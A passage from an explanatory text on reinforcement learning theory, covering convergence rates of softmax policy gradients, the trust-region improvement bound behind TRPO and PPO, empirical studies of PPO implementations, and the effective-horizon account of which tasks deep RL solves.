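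The proof first shows that the value of every state rises towards a limit. If some action still had a positive advantage in that limit, its probability would have to go to zero, because the gradient goes to zero. But a positive advantage keeps the action's own parameter rising, so its probability could go to zero only if other parameters in the same state went to infinity. The hard part of the proof is showing that gradient ascent can't produce this combination.

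Nothing in the argument says how long convergence takes. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that it could be exponentially slow, and derived rates only for modified methods. Two of these rates depend on the distribution mismatch coefficient, which compares where an optimal policy spends its time with where training episodes start:

$$D = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

If the fruit-picking robot starts in the poor patch with $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy has a discounted share of 0.1 in the poor patch and 0.9 in the rich one. When half of the training episodes start in each patch, $D = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. When only one episode in a hundred starts in the rich patch, $D = 90$. The bounds on the number of steps grow with $D^2$, so they are 2,500 times larger in the second case. If no episode starts in the rich patch, $D$ is infinite and the bounds provide no guarantee, even though the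 robot could still walk there.

Even with $D = 1.8$, the guarantee is weak. Projected gradient ascent, one of the modified methods, uses the probabilities as the parameters. Its bound guarantees that the robot comes within 1 of the optimal value only after about 750 million exact gradient steps, in a task with two states. The bound for the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how much each parameter affects the policy, is 200 steps and doesn't depend on $D$.

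Some dependence on starting states is unavoidable for the ordinary gradient. Agarwal and colleagues built a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end, and considered policies that give the correct action a probability below a quarter in every state. With $H = 600$, the gradient at such a policy is smaller than $10^{-71}$, yet the policy's value is at least 75 short of the optimum, so a tiny gradient does not show that a policy is close to optimal. Algorithms designed for exploration can solve the same chain with a polynomial number of samples.

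### A bandit that takes too long

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied the missing rate by proving that, with exact gradients, the gap to the optimal value shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. They also proved that plain softmax policy gradient cannot do better than $1/t$ in the long run. How fast this is in practice depends heavily on the constant multiplying $1/t$, as a bandit example shows.

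In a bandit, the softmax gradient for an action $a$ is $\pi(a)\,(r(a) - J)$, where $J$ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose the best action has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, and $J$ is 0.9. The gradient for that action is then $0.001 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.0001$. With the step size of 0.4 from Mei and colleagues' theorem, the first update raises the action's parameter by 0.00004.

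If there is only one other action, which always gives a reward of 0.9, the time the policy takes to give both actions equal probability is easy to calculate. The gradient grows with the probability of the better action, so nearly all of this time passes while that probability is still small. The table compares this time with the number of steps after which the theorem guarantees the same result, and with the time the natural policy gradient takes at the same step size.

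| Starting probability of the better action | Steps to reach 50% | Steps guaranteed by the $1/t$ theorem | Steps with the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,350 | 1 million | 115 |
| 0.001 | 12,700 | 100 million | 173 |
| 0.000001 | 12.5 million | 100 trillion | 345 |

The theorem bounds the gap by $5/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. With $c = 0.001$, the bound is vacuous for the first 50 million steps because it stays above 0.1, the largest gap possible in this bandit. A small $c$ does slow convergence, but by much less than the bound implies.

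The natural gradient is fast here because its update is proportional to the advantage alone, without the factor $\pi(a)$. But these numbers are all for an agent that knows its gradient exactly. A real agent has to try the better action to find out that it is better. If it picks that action with probability 0.001, about 90% of batches of 100 attempts won't include it. Every reward in such a batch is 0.9, so subtracting the batch average leaves zero and the agent learns nothing, even with the natural gradient. GRPO likewise learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores.

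A third action can slow learning further. Mei and colleagues simulated a bandit with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, again with exact gradients. When the starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to stop choosing the second-best action nearly every time. The average reward at the second start is about 0.15, so the best two actions both have rewards far above average. The second-best action is five times as likely as the best, so its parameter rises more than four times as fast. By the time the average reward approaches 0.9, the policy chooses the second-best action almost every time.

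The obvious fix is to keep probabilities away from zero, which practitioners had long done with an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for spreading its choices. Mei and colleagues proved that this bonus makes the error shrink exponentially instead of as $1/t$, even when exact gradients remove any need to explore. But the bonus also changes which policy is optimal. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the optimal policy in the two-action example chooses the better action only 73% of the time. As with target networks, the proof explained something that already worked. It also gave a new reason to use the bonus, which most people had understood as an aid to exploration and not as a way to speed up the optimization itself.

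### Why a uniform start is not enough

In a bandit, the agent can avoid a small $c$ by starting with equal action probabilities. Mei and colleagues showed that the best action's probability then never falls below its starting value, so with two actions the bound is a reasonable $20/t$. This guarantee does not extend to tasks with many states.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per state. They gave the agent exact gradients, a policy that starts uniform, and training episodes that start in every state equally often. For $\gamma$ above 0.96 and enough states, the number of steps needed to bring the average gap below 0.07 is at least

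$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. The exponent is itself exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to plan.

The construction is a chain of states in which the right action has a positive advantage only once the policy acts well in earlier states. Until then, the advantage is negative, and gradient ascent correctly lowers the action's probability. The longer this lasts, the smaller the probability becomes. By the time the advantage turns positive, the probability is tiny and has to climb back up, as in the bandit. Li and colleagues show that the learning time of a state is at least about the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the state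 two places later takes at least about 32,000, the state four places later 5.6 million, and the state six places later 13 billion.

The exponential delay is consistent with both the $1/t$ rate and the convergence theorem. In these tasks, the lowest probability $c$ is so small that the constant in front of $1/t$ contains the whole delay. The theorem guarantees convergence but doesn't bound how long it takes. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) presents the two results together and likewise explains that the method stalls when the optimal action's probability is close to zero. As with tabular Q-learning on the deep sea task, convergence is guaranteed but can take far too long to be practical.

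Li and colleagues chose the rewards and transitions carefully to produce the delay, and most tasks that people care about presumably don't look like that, so the lower bound doesn't predict how long training will usually take. It is more useful for diagnosis. When training stalls, it gives a reason to check whether the policy has nearly abandoned an action that later learning has made valuable. Li and colleagues also suggest that the result helps explain why PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which they describe as based on the natural gradient, work better than the plain policy gradient. That is plausible, but the fast rate applies to the exact natural gradient in the tabular setting, which PPO only loosely resembles.

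### Neural networks that barely move

*Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves a convergence rate for a version of PPO with neural networks. This version replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Each round fits one network to the Q-function by TD learning, then fits a second network to an improved policy. After $K$ rounds, the best policy found so far has a gap from optimal of order $1/\sqrt{K}$.

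Both networks have one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The output weights are fixed at random values of $+1$ or $-1$. Training changes only the input weights, and after every step the algorithm pulls them back to within a distance $R$ of their starting values if they have moved farther.

The required width of the policy network grows at least as fast as $K^6$, where $K$ is the number of rounds. If every other factor in the formula equals 1, 100 rounds require $10^{12}$ units. Halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds and therefore about 4,000 times as many units.

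The proof needs this width to make the network behave like a linear model. Each unit starts with weights of length about 1. If all of the weights together may move a distance of 1, a typical unit in a network of $10^{12}$ units moves by about a millionth. That is too little to change which inputs switch it on, except for inputs very near the boundary. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is a weighted sum of fixed quantities, and the theory of linear features from the previous section largely applies. In a network of 100 units, each would move by about a tenth, and enough of them could switch to make the approximation inaccurate.

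For the same reason, the theorem does not cover feature learning. In the linear regime, the random starting weights determine the features, and training changes only how the network combines them. A network that learns to play a game from its screen has to extract useful features from the pixels, such as the position and direction of a ball, and its hidden layers learn to do that because their weights change substantially. The theorem assumes that the fixed random features can already represent the Q-function of every policy, which leaves little for the hidden layer to learn.

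Liu and colleagues' analysis therefore does not guarantee anything about PPO as people run it, but it is relevant to the practical problem of choosing the penalty's strength. In their analysis, the best strength depends on the accumulated errors of both networks, which vary from task to task. This fits the experience of PPO's designers, who found that no single setting worked well everywhere.

### An update that is not a gradient

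All of these proofs assume that the agent follows the gradient of its expected reward, at least on average, but many implementations don't follow it. In the single-episode estimate above, a reward at time $t'$ carries the factor $\gamma^{t'}$, which counts from the start of the episode. This factor is the product of $\gamma^{t'-t}$, which discounts the reward from the moment of the action, and $\gamma^t$, which discounts the action. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^t$ is below 0.007 for the 500th step, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode, and programmers usually leave $\gamma^t$ out.

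*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update direction need not be the gradient of any function, so the updates may not steadily improve any quantity. It also shows that on some tasks, the exact expected updates lead to the worst possible policy.

A two-step task shows how that can happen. The agent chooses left or right twice, and because the two states look the same to it, a single parameter sets the probability of going left in both. Going left the first time gives a reward of 1.05 one step later, and going left the second time gives an immediate reward of −1. Going right gives no reward. Always going left is the best policy, with a total reward of 0.05, or 0.045 when discounted with $\gamma = 0.9$.

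In the correct gradient, the discounted gain of $0.9 \times 1.05 = 0.945$ exceeds the discounted loss of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the update makes left more likely. Without the outer discount factor, the loss is 1, which exceeds the gain of 0.945. The updates then make right more likely until the agent always goes right and earns nothing. No policy of this kind earns less, with or without discounting.

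The example depends on the shared parameter. In a table, each state has its own parameters, so leaving out the outer factor only changes how fast they move. The example also depends on discounting. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same undiscounted advantage, so it has no outer factor to leave out. For discounted tasks with neural networks, leaving out the factor departs from the theory, and programmers accept this because the correct version uses their data poorly.

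### How accurate the gradients were

Practice also departs from the proofs because its gradient estimates are noisy. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured this noise for PPO and TRPO on simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. Standard implementations at the time estimated each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. The researchers computed a near-exact gradient from ten million pairs and compared gradient directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

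The agreement was poor, and sometimes zero or negative. It got worse as training went on and was worse on Humanoid, the hardest task, but the agents still improved.

Ilyas and colleagues left open why training works despite such noisy gradient estimates. Part of the answer may be that independent errors cancel over many small steps. Suppose the noise in each estimate is ten times as large as the true gradient, so the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.1. Over 100 steps in which the true gradient hardly changes, the true gradients add up to 100 units. The noise points in a different direction each time, so it also adds up to only about 100 units, and the similarity of the combined movement is about 0.7. This works only if the estimates are close to unbiased, so low bias is the one property from the derivation that practical algorithms need.

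They also examined the value network, which provides the baseline. It fitted its training targets well, including on new data, but its predictions on the Walker2d task differed from the true values by about 50%. A near-exact value function would have reduced the noise in the gradient estimates much more. With 2,000 samples, the network seemed to improve these estimates only slightly compared with using no baseline, but agents trained without a baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward. Theory correctly predicts that a baseline helps. It also led the researchers to expect the value network to help more as training progressed, but it didn't.

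These figures describe 2018 implementations, run on simulated robots with small batches. Ilyas and colleagues cite a claim that much of deep RL's instability disappears with larger batches. But more data did not resolve every mismatch. TRPO and PPO maximize a surrogate objective instead of the true reward, using data from the previous policy to estimate how good a new one would be. Later in training, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, but PPO's steps still consistently lowered that reward. Sampling noise can therefore explain TRPO's failures, but PPO's must come at least partly from the objective itself.

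## Trust regions: from an improvement theorem to PPO

Ilyas and colleagues found that PPO's steps could raise its surrogate objective while lowering the true reward. That surrogate is based on an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. The TRPO and PPO papers state most of the approximations made between the identity and the algorithms, so we can check how much of the improvement theorem still applies to PPO.

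### The identity behind the surrogate

Suppose an agent has been following a policy $\mu$ and considers switching to a policy $\pi$. The performance-difference identity gives the change in expected return $J$:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $d^{\pi}$ is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in each state, and $A^{\mu}$ is the advantage under the old policy. The gain from switching is therefore the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path.

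On average, the advantage of a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $r+\gamma V^{\mu}(s')-V^{\mu}(s)$. The proof adds up these terms over an episode, with discounting, so that every value except the first cancels. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

For the fruit-picking robot with $\gamma=0.9$, an old policy that always picks is worth 5 in the poor patch and 10 in the rich one, so walking out of the poor patch has an advantage of $0.9\times10-5=4$. A robot that starts in the poor patch, walks to the rich one and picks there collects this advantage once. Its later actions have zero advantage because the old policy would also pick there. The total gain is therefore 4, which matches the difference between the values of 5 and 9 found earlier.

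To use the identity, the agent would have to know where the new policy will spend its time before trying it. The surrogate avoids this by using the old policy's states:

$$L_{\mu}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\mu},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big]$$

The surrogate's prediction can be badly wrong. The robot's old policy stays in the poor patch forever, so the surrogate adds the advantage of 4 at every step and predicts a gain of 40, in a task where no policy earns more than 10. It also predicts a gain of 40 for a policy that walks in both patches, because the old policy never visits the rich patch and the surrogate gives no weight to changes there. That policy walks back and forth and earns nothing, which is 5 less than the old policy earns. A neural network could easily learn it, since both patches share the network's parameters and making walking more likely in one may make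 it more likely in the other.

### How far a policy can safely move

The surrogate is accurate for small changes, because its value and its slope match those of the true return at the old policy. Kakade and Langford bounded its error for mixtures, which follow the old policy most of the time and another policy with a small probability. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any two policies:

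$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L_{\mu}(\pi)-\frac{4\,\xi\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2$$

$D$ is the total variation (TV) distance between the two policies in the state where they differ most. TV distance is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. $\xi$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

The square comes from a thought experiment in which both policies act with the same random numbers. They can then be made to choose the same action with probability at least $1-D$ at every step. The surrogate correctly accounts for their first disagreement. It is inaccurate only when they disagree again later, and two disagreements occur with probability of order $D^2$.

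The robot example shows how conservative the bound is. Suppose the new policy walks out of the poor patch with probability $p$ and otherwise behaves like the old one, so that $D=p$. The advantage with the largest absolute value is $-5.5$, for walking out of the rich patch.

| Probability of walking, $p$ | Gain predicted by the surrogate | True gain | Gain guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
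| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2.1 | −15.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 4 | −1,940 |

All of these changes improve the policy, and the largest improves it most, but the bound guarantees improvement only up to about $p=0.02$.

At the more usual $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is $39{,}600\,\xi D^2$. The surrogate can rise by at most $200\,\xi D$, because moving probability $D$ from the worst action to the best one adds at most $2\xi D$ per step, and the discount weights sum to 100. The gain can exceed the penalty only if $D$ is below about 0.005.

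Part of this strictness comes from a loose last step in the proof. The line before it gives a smaller penalty, $396\,\xi D^2/(0.01+0.99D)$, which raises the limit to about 0.01. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes the theorem with a 2 in place of the 4, although the 2015 proof supports only the 4. The 2 reduces the penalty to $19{,}800\,\xi D^2$ and also puts the limit at about 0.01.

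PPO usually aims to keep the probability of each action within 20% of its old value. Even if it succeeds, $D$ can reach 0.1, when half of the probability rises by 20% and the other half falls by 20%. The surrogate gain is then at most $20\,\xi$, while the penalty is $396\,\xi$ in the published form and $36\,\xi$ in the sharper one, so neither version guarantees an improvement. In the thought experiment, two policies this far apart can choose different actions at one step in ten on average, so over 100 steps they almost certainly differ at least once.

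### What TRPO changed

Schulman and colleagues began with an algorithm that the theorem does cover. In each round it maximizes the surrogate minus the penalty. Leaving the policy unchanged would score 0, so the maximum is at least 0. The true return rises by at least this maximum, so it never falls from one round to the next.

This argument holds for neural network policies as well as lookup tables, unlike most of the theorems in the previous sections. It assumes exact advantages and a maximization that never lowers the objective below its starting value. Its guarantee is also much weaker than those of the tabular theorems, because a policy that never changes satisfies it.

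For the penalty, they replaced the squared TV distance with the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between old and new action probabilities. KL is easier to optimize, and the squared TV distance is never larger. TRPO, the algorithm they actually ran, then departed from the theorem in several ways:

- It replaced the penalty with a constraint, a trust region, because the theorem's penalty made the steps prohibitively small and a single milder penalty was hard to choose.
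- It constrained the average KL over the states that the old policy visits, because checking the maximum over all states was impractical.
- It used estimated advantages, whose errors the theorem ignores.
- It solved the constrained problem approximately, then shortened the step until the surrogate improved and the constraint held. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took a step that ruined the policy.

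TRPO limited the average KL to 0.01 in all the robot experiments. Pinsker's inequality says that the squared TV distance is at most half the KL, so guaranteeing that $D$ stays under 0.01 with this bound would require a KL below 0.0002 in every state. TRPO's limit was 50 times larger and applied only to the average over states.

Averaging the KL over the states the old policy visits can hide a harmful change in the policy. Suppose the robot's new policy leaves the poor patch with probability 0.01 and always leaves the rich one. The old policy never visits the rich patch, so the average KL is about 0.01, roughly TRPO's limit, even though the KL in the rich patch is infinite. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.4, but the true return falls from 5 to about 4.9.

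The departures from the theory helped in the experiments. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. The natural policy gradient, which amounts to using a fixed penalty instead of a constraint, did well on two easier tasks but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, even with a tuned step size. The researchers could test the maximum-KL constraint only on balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average-KL constraint.

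*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later justified using the average by deriving an improvement bound with an average divergence in place of the maximum, and offered this bound as a new theoretical foundation for TRPO. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed this approach for agents that must also keep other quantities, such as damage to a robot, below a limit. In their bound, the penalty is proportional to the average TV distance instead of the squared maximum.

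From this, Achiam and colleagues derived a guarantee for TRPO's update, which limits how much a step can lower the return but does not ensure an improvement. With an average KL of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, the return can fall by at most about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. If returns lie between 0 and 100, the bound is vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07. They also derived an update that, by their bound, would never lower the return, but they did not use it because its steps would have been too small in practice.

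### PPO's clipping rule

TRPO's constrained step is expensive and complicated to program. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. PPO's main objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\;\bar r_t\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

The ratio $r_t$ is the new probability of the action taken at time $t$ divided by its old probability, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. The average of $r_t\hat A_t$ over the old policy's data estimates the surrogate up to a constant factor, because the ratio corrects for the old policy having chosen the actions. The clipped ratio $\bar r_t$ equals $r_t$ when $r_t$ is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. A common choice is $\epsilon=0.2$.

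The minimum decides when the clip takes effect:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gradient: the good action is already likely enough |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Gradient makes the good action more likely |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient: the bad action is already unlikely enough |
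| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Gradient makes the bad action less likely |

PPO's objective stops increasing once an action's probability has moved far enough in the direction that the data support, but moves in the wrong direction still lower it. The full objective also subtracts the value network's squared error and can add an entropy bonus, each with its own weight. PPO then takes many gradient steps on the same batch.

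Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability ratio past a limit, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from passing it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that all ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping doesn't change the first gradient step, however large it is. Once a ratio has passed the limit in the favoured direction, its term has zero gradient and can't pull it back, while gradients from other samples still move the shared parameters. When they measured PPO on the Humanoid task, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL stayed small.

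The rule also checks only the action the agent took. The TV distance in a state is half the average of $|r-1|$ over the old policy's actions, and Qi and colleagues describe the clip as a test of this average from a single sample. If an action's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81 and passes, although 0.19 of the probability has moved. At least one other action's ratio must then be far too high, but the old policy chose the other actions only 1% of the time. This matters more for language models, with their large vocabularies, than for the robots in PPO's first tests.

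Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Objective | Average score across settings tried |
|---|---|
| Surrogate with no limit | −0.39 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| KL penalty adjusted during training | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Clipping | 0.70 to 0.82 |

The surrogate clearly needed some limit when the agent took many steps on one batch, as the theory predicts, although the negative score without a limit was due to a single task, Half Cheetah. The theory is much less useful for setting the strength of the limit. At $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem's penalty corresponds to a coefficient of about 400 times the largest advantage, while the best fixed coefficient in the experiment was 3. Schulman and colleagues noted that the theorem also suggests using a penalty, but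 penalties did slightly worse than clipping.

### Where PPO's lead over TRPO came from

PPO beat TRPO in the 2017 experiments, and many researchers credited clipping. Engstrom and colleagues tested this explanation by examining OpenAI's standard implementation. They found nine choices that the PPO paper had mentioned only in passing or not at all. These included dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread, normalizing the observations, initializing the networks with a particular kind of random weights, and lowering the learning rate during training.

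They then trained PPO without these choices and TRPO with versions of them. Each score in the table is the average reward of at least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the code-level choices | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the code-level choices | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that code-level choices accounted for most of PPO's lead over TRPO. On Walker2d, PPO without these choices did no better than TRPO. On Hopper, PPO's lead fell from 470 points to 99 when neither algorithm used them. On Humanoid, TRPO with these choices beat standard PPO by more than 200 points.

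PPO even worked without clipping when Engstrom and colleagues tuned its other settings separately, scoring 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. In the 2017 comparison, where the unclipped version scored −0.39, Schulman and colleagues had kept the other settings fixed. The learning rates Engstrom and colleagues selected for the unclipped policy were four to eight times lower than those for standard PPO, and a low learning rate also keeps the new policy close to the old one. So the result suggests that clipping is replaceable, but doesn't show that large policy changes are safe.

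These experiments fit the earlier finding that Engstrom and colleagues started from. Peter Henderson and others had shown that the final reward of nominally the same algorithm depended heavily on whose code was used. Castro also cites their 2018 paper for the sensitivity of results to network architecture and reward scaling. None of these factors appears in the improvement theorem. A comparison between TRPO and PPO that ignores them cannot show which trust region is better.

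### The benchmark is not the MDP in the proof

The improvement theorem concerns the return in a particular MDP, but Castro (2025) argues that researchers rarely specify which MDP their benchmark implements. Although his experiments used DQN on Atari games, the problem is just as relevant to PPO, because researchers test PPO on the same games.

Atari agents see four stacked frames instead of the machine's state, so Castro treats the games as partly hidden from the agent. He finds that how many frames each action is repeated for also affects scores. The theorem uses advantages defined on the true state, but a value network that sees only the images can at best estimate an average over the states that would produce them.

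Reward clipping changes the objective. Ignoring discounting, a policy that collects a single reward of 1,000 has a clipped return of 1, while a policy that collects two rewards of 1 has a clipped return of 2. An update from the first policy to the second therefore counts as an improvement under the theorem, even though it lowers the game score by 998 points.

Software libraries also differ in when they end an episode. In games with several lives, two of the popular libraries that Castro examined end the training episode by default when the player loses a life, and two others continue until the game is over. Ending the episode when a life is lost counts all later reward as zero, including any the agent could still earn with its remaining lives. Castro found that this option alone could change DQN's scores considerably.

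The mismatch between discounted training and undiscounted scores also affects this theorem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, a blog post on robot control, Tessler argues that people generally choose $\gamma=0.99$ because it stabilises the algorithm, not because they care less about later rewards. In his tests of another deep RL algorithm, 0.99 worked best for Hopper, but Swimmer needed a longer planning horizon. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the largest $D$ that the theorem's published bound can certify from 0.005 to 0.0005. At $\gamma=1$, which matches the reported scores, the bound's penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement bound for language models, where every answer has a maximum length.

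The first two of Castro's six recommendations address this gap. Castro asks researchers to state how the formalism maps onto the implementation, and to report the discount factors used for training and for evaluation, keeping the evaluation discount the same for all the algorithms they compare. This would let readers see which return an algorithm is supposed to improve, though it would not make the theorem's assumptions true.

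### How much of PPO came from the theorem

On one reading of this history, PPO resulted from the theorem. The product of ratio and advantage in PPO's objective comes directly from Kakade and Langford's analysis, and PPO was designed to emulate TRPO's monotonic improvement. The analysis also explains why an agent that takes many steps on one batch must limit how far its policy moves.

The other reading is that the theorem only motivated a heuristic that works for different reasons. The 20% limit doesn't come from the theorem and isn't enforced by clipping, and careful tuning can replace clipping. The theory may not require a trust region either. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, 2023) constrains the largest advantage-weighted ratio instead, claims the same monotonic guarantee and reports better results than TRPO and PPO.

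The theorem partly informed PPO's design. It supplied the surrogate objective and a good reason to limit each update. However, it did not give a usable size for that limit, and its guarantee does not cover PPO.

Recent papers on language models still start from the 2015 bound. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to motivate a family of training objectives. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) says that a rising surrogate guarantees improvement as long as the policy's deviation is controlled. This guarantee holds only if the surrogate gain exceeds the penalty, which the bound cannot ensure at the step sizes PPO normally allows.

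Returning to the theorem can still lead to a better algorithm. Qi and colleagues replaced the test on sampled ratios with a direct estimate of the TV distance or KL divergence. Their method learned faster and more stably than clipped baselines in five large language-model experiments, though they still had to tune the size of the trust region.

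## Predicting which tasks deep reinforcement learning will solve

PPO and DQN learn to play some games well and make little or no progress in others. Convergence theorems can't explain the difference, because they guarantee the same result for every task that meets their assumptions. Someone choosing an algorithm needs to know how long it will take on a particular task. Sample complexity theory addresses this by counting the interactions an algorithm needs to find a policy of a stated quality.

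### The worst case

Suppose an agent has to open a lock with three dials of ten digits each, and gets a reward only for the right combination. Each failed attempt rules out one of 1,000 combinations, so the agent needs about 500 attempts for an even chance of success. A task with $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode has $A^T$ possible action sequences, and in the worst case only one of them earns a reward.

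*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves a worst-case bound for deterministic tasks, in which an action in a given state always has the same result. If an episode has $T$ steps, with $A$ actions available at each, trying action sequences in random order finds an optimal policy with probability at least one half within about $T A^T/2$ steps. For any algorithm, there is a task on which that algorithm does essentially no better. The number of steps needed in the worst case therefore grows exponentially with the horizon $T$.

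In the lock-like tasks behind this theorem, every action sequence leads to a different state. Many tasks have far fewer states than sequences, and an agent that tracks what it has tried can exploit this. The deep sea task with $N=50$ has $2^{50}$ sequences but only 1,275 reachable states. For an algorithm that seeks out untried actions, the bound in a deterministic task is $SAT$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states. For this deep sea task, that is 127,500 steps, or 2,550 episodes, compared with about $10^{15}$ episodes for an agent that acts at random.

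Judging by the worst case, PPO and DQN should fail on long tasks because they explore mostly at random. But they often succeed, so the tasks people give them must be easier than the worst case in some way.

### Exact tables for 155 tasks

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan needed tasks that were realistic but small enough to analyse exactly. Nobody knew even how many states many popular benchmarks had. The researchers wrote a program that visited every state and recorded every transition and reward in tables, and used it to build BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic MDPs. It contains 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of computer-generated game levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid worlds). Some have tens of millions of states. To keep the tables manageable, the researchers limited the horizon to between 10 and 200 steps, so many of the Atari tasks cover only the opening of a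 game.

PPO and DQN each ran for five million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. This is a strict standard, since an agent that finished slightly below the best possible score counted as a failure.

A random policy chooses every action with equal probability. Unexpectedly, the tables also showed that always choosing the action with the highest value in this policy's exact Q-function was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 77% of those tasks, but only 29% of the other 51.

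The property fails for the fruit-picking robot when $\gamma=0.9$. If the robot acts at random after its first action, picking in the poor patch is worth 3.76 and walking to the rich patch is worth 3.49. Walking is worth less because a robot acting at random soon leaves the rich patch. A robot that chose greedily by these values would therefore stay in the poor patch, although walking is optimal. One round of value iteration corrects this. If the robot makes the best choice at its second step and acts at random only after that, picking is worth 3.89 and walking is worth 4.04.

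### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm around this observation, called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, a search depth $k$ and a number of trials $m$, and it chooses the actions of an episode one at a time:

1. For every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions, GORP runs $m$ episodes. Each begins with the actions already chosen, continues with the sequence under test and ends with random actions.
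2. GORP averages the rewards for each sequence and permanently adopts the first action of the best one.
3. It repeats this for the next step until it has chosen all $T$ actions.

There are $T$ rounds, each with $A^k$ sequences, $m$ episodes per sequence and $T$ steps per episode, so the total cost is $T^2A^km$. The effective horizon $H$ combines $k$ and $m$ in a single exponent:

$$T^2A^km = T^2A^{H}, \qquad H = k+\log_A m$$

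Here $m$ is the smallest number of trials that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and $k$ is the depth that minimizes $H$. With three actions, a depth of 2 and 81 trials, GORP needs $T^2\times9\times81=T^2\times3^6$ environment steps, so $H=6$.

The robot needs $k=2$, and it also needs a large $m$ because the two actions differ by only 0.15, which randomness in the trials can easily hide. In general, the smaller the gap between the best action and the next best, the more trials are needed.

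Three versions of a task with two actions and 50 steps show what $H$ measures. In all of them, one particular sequence is best.

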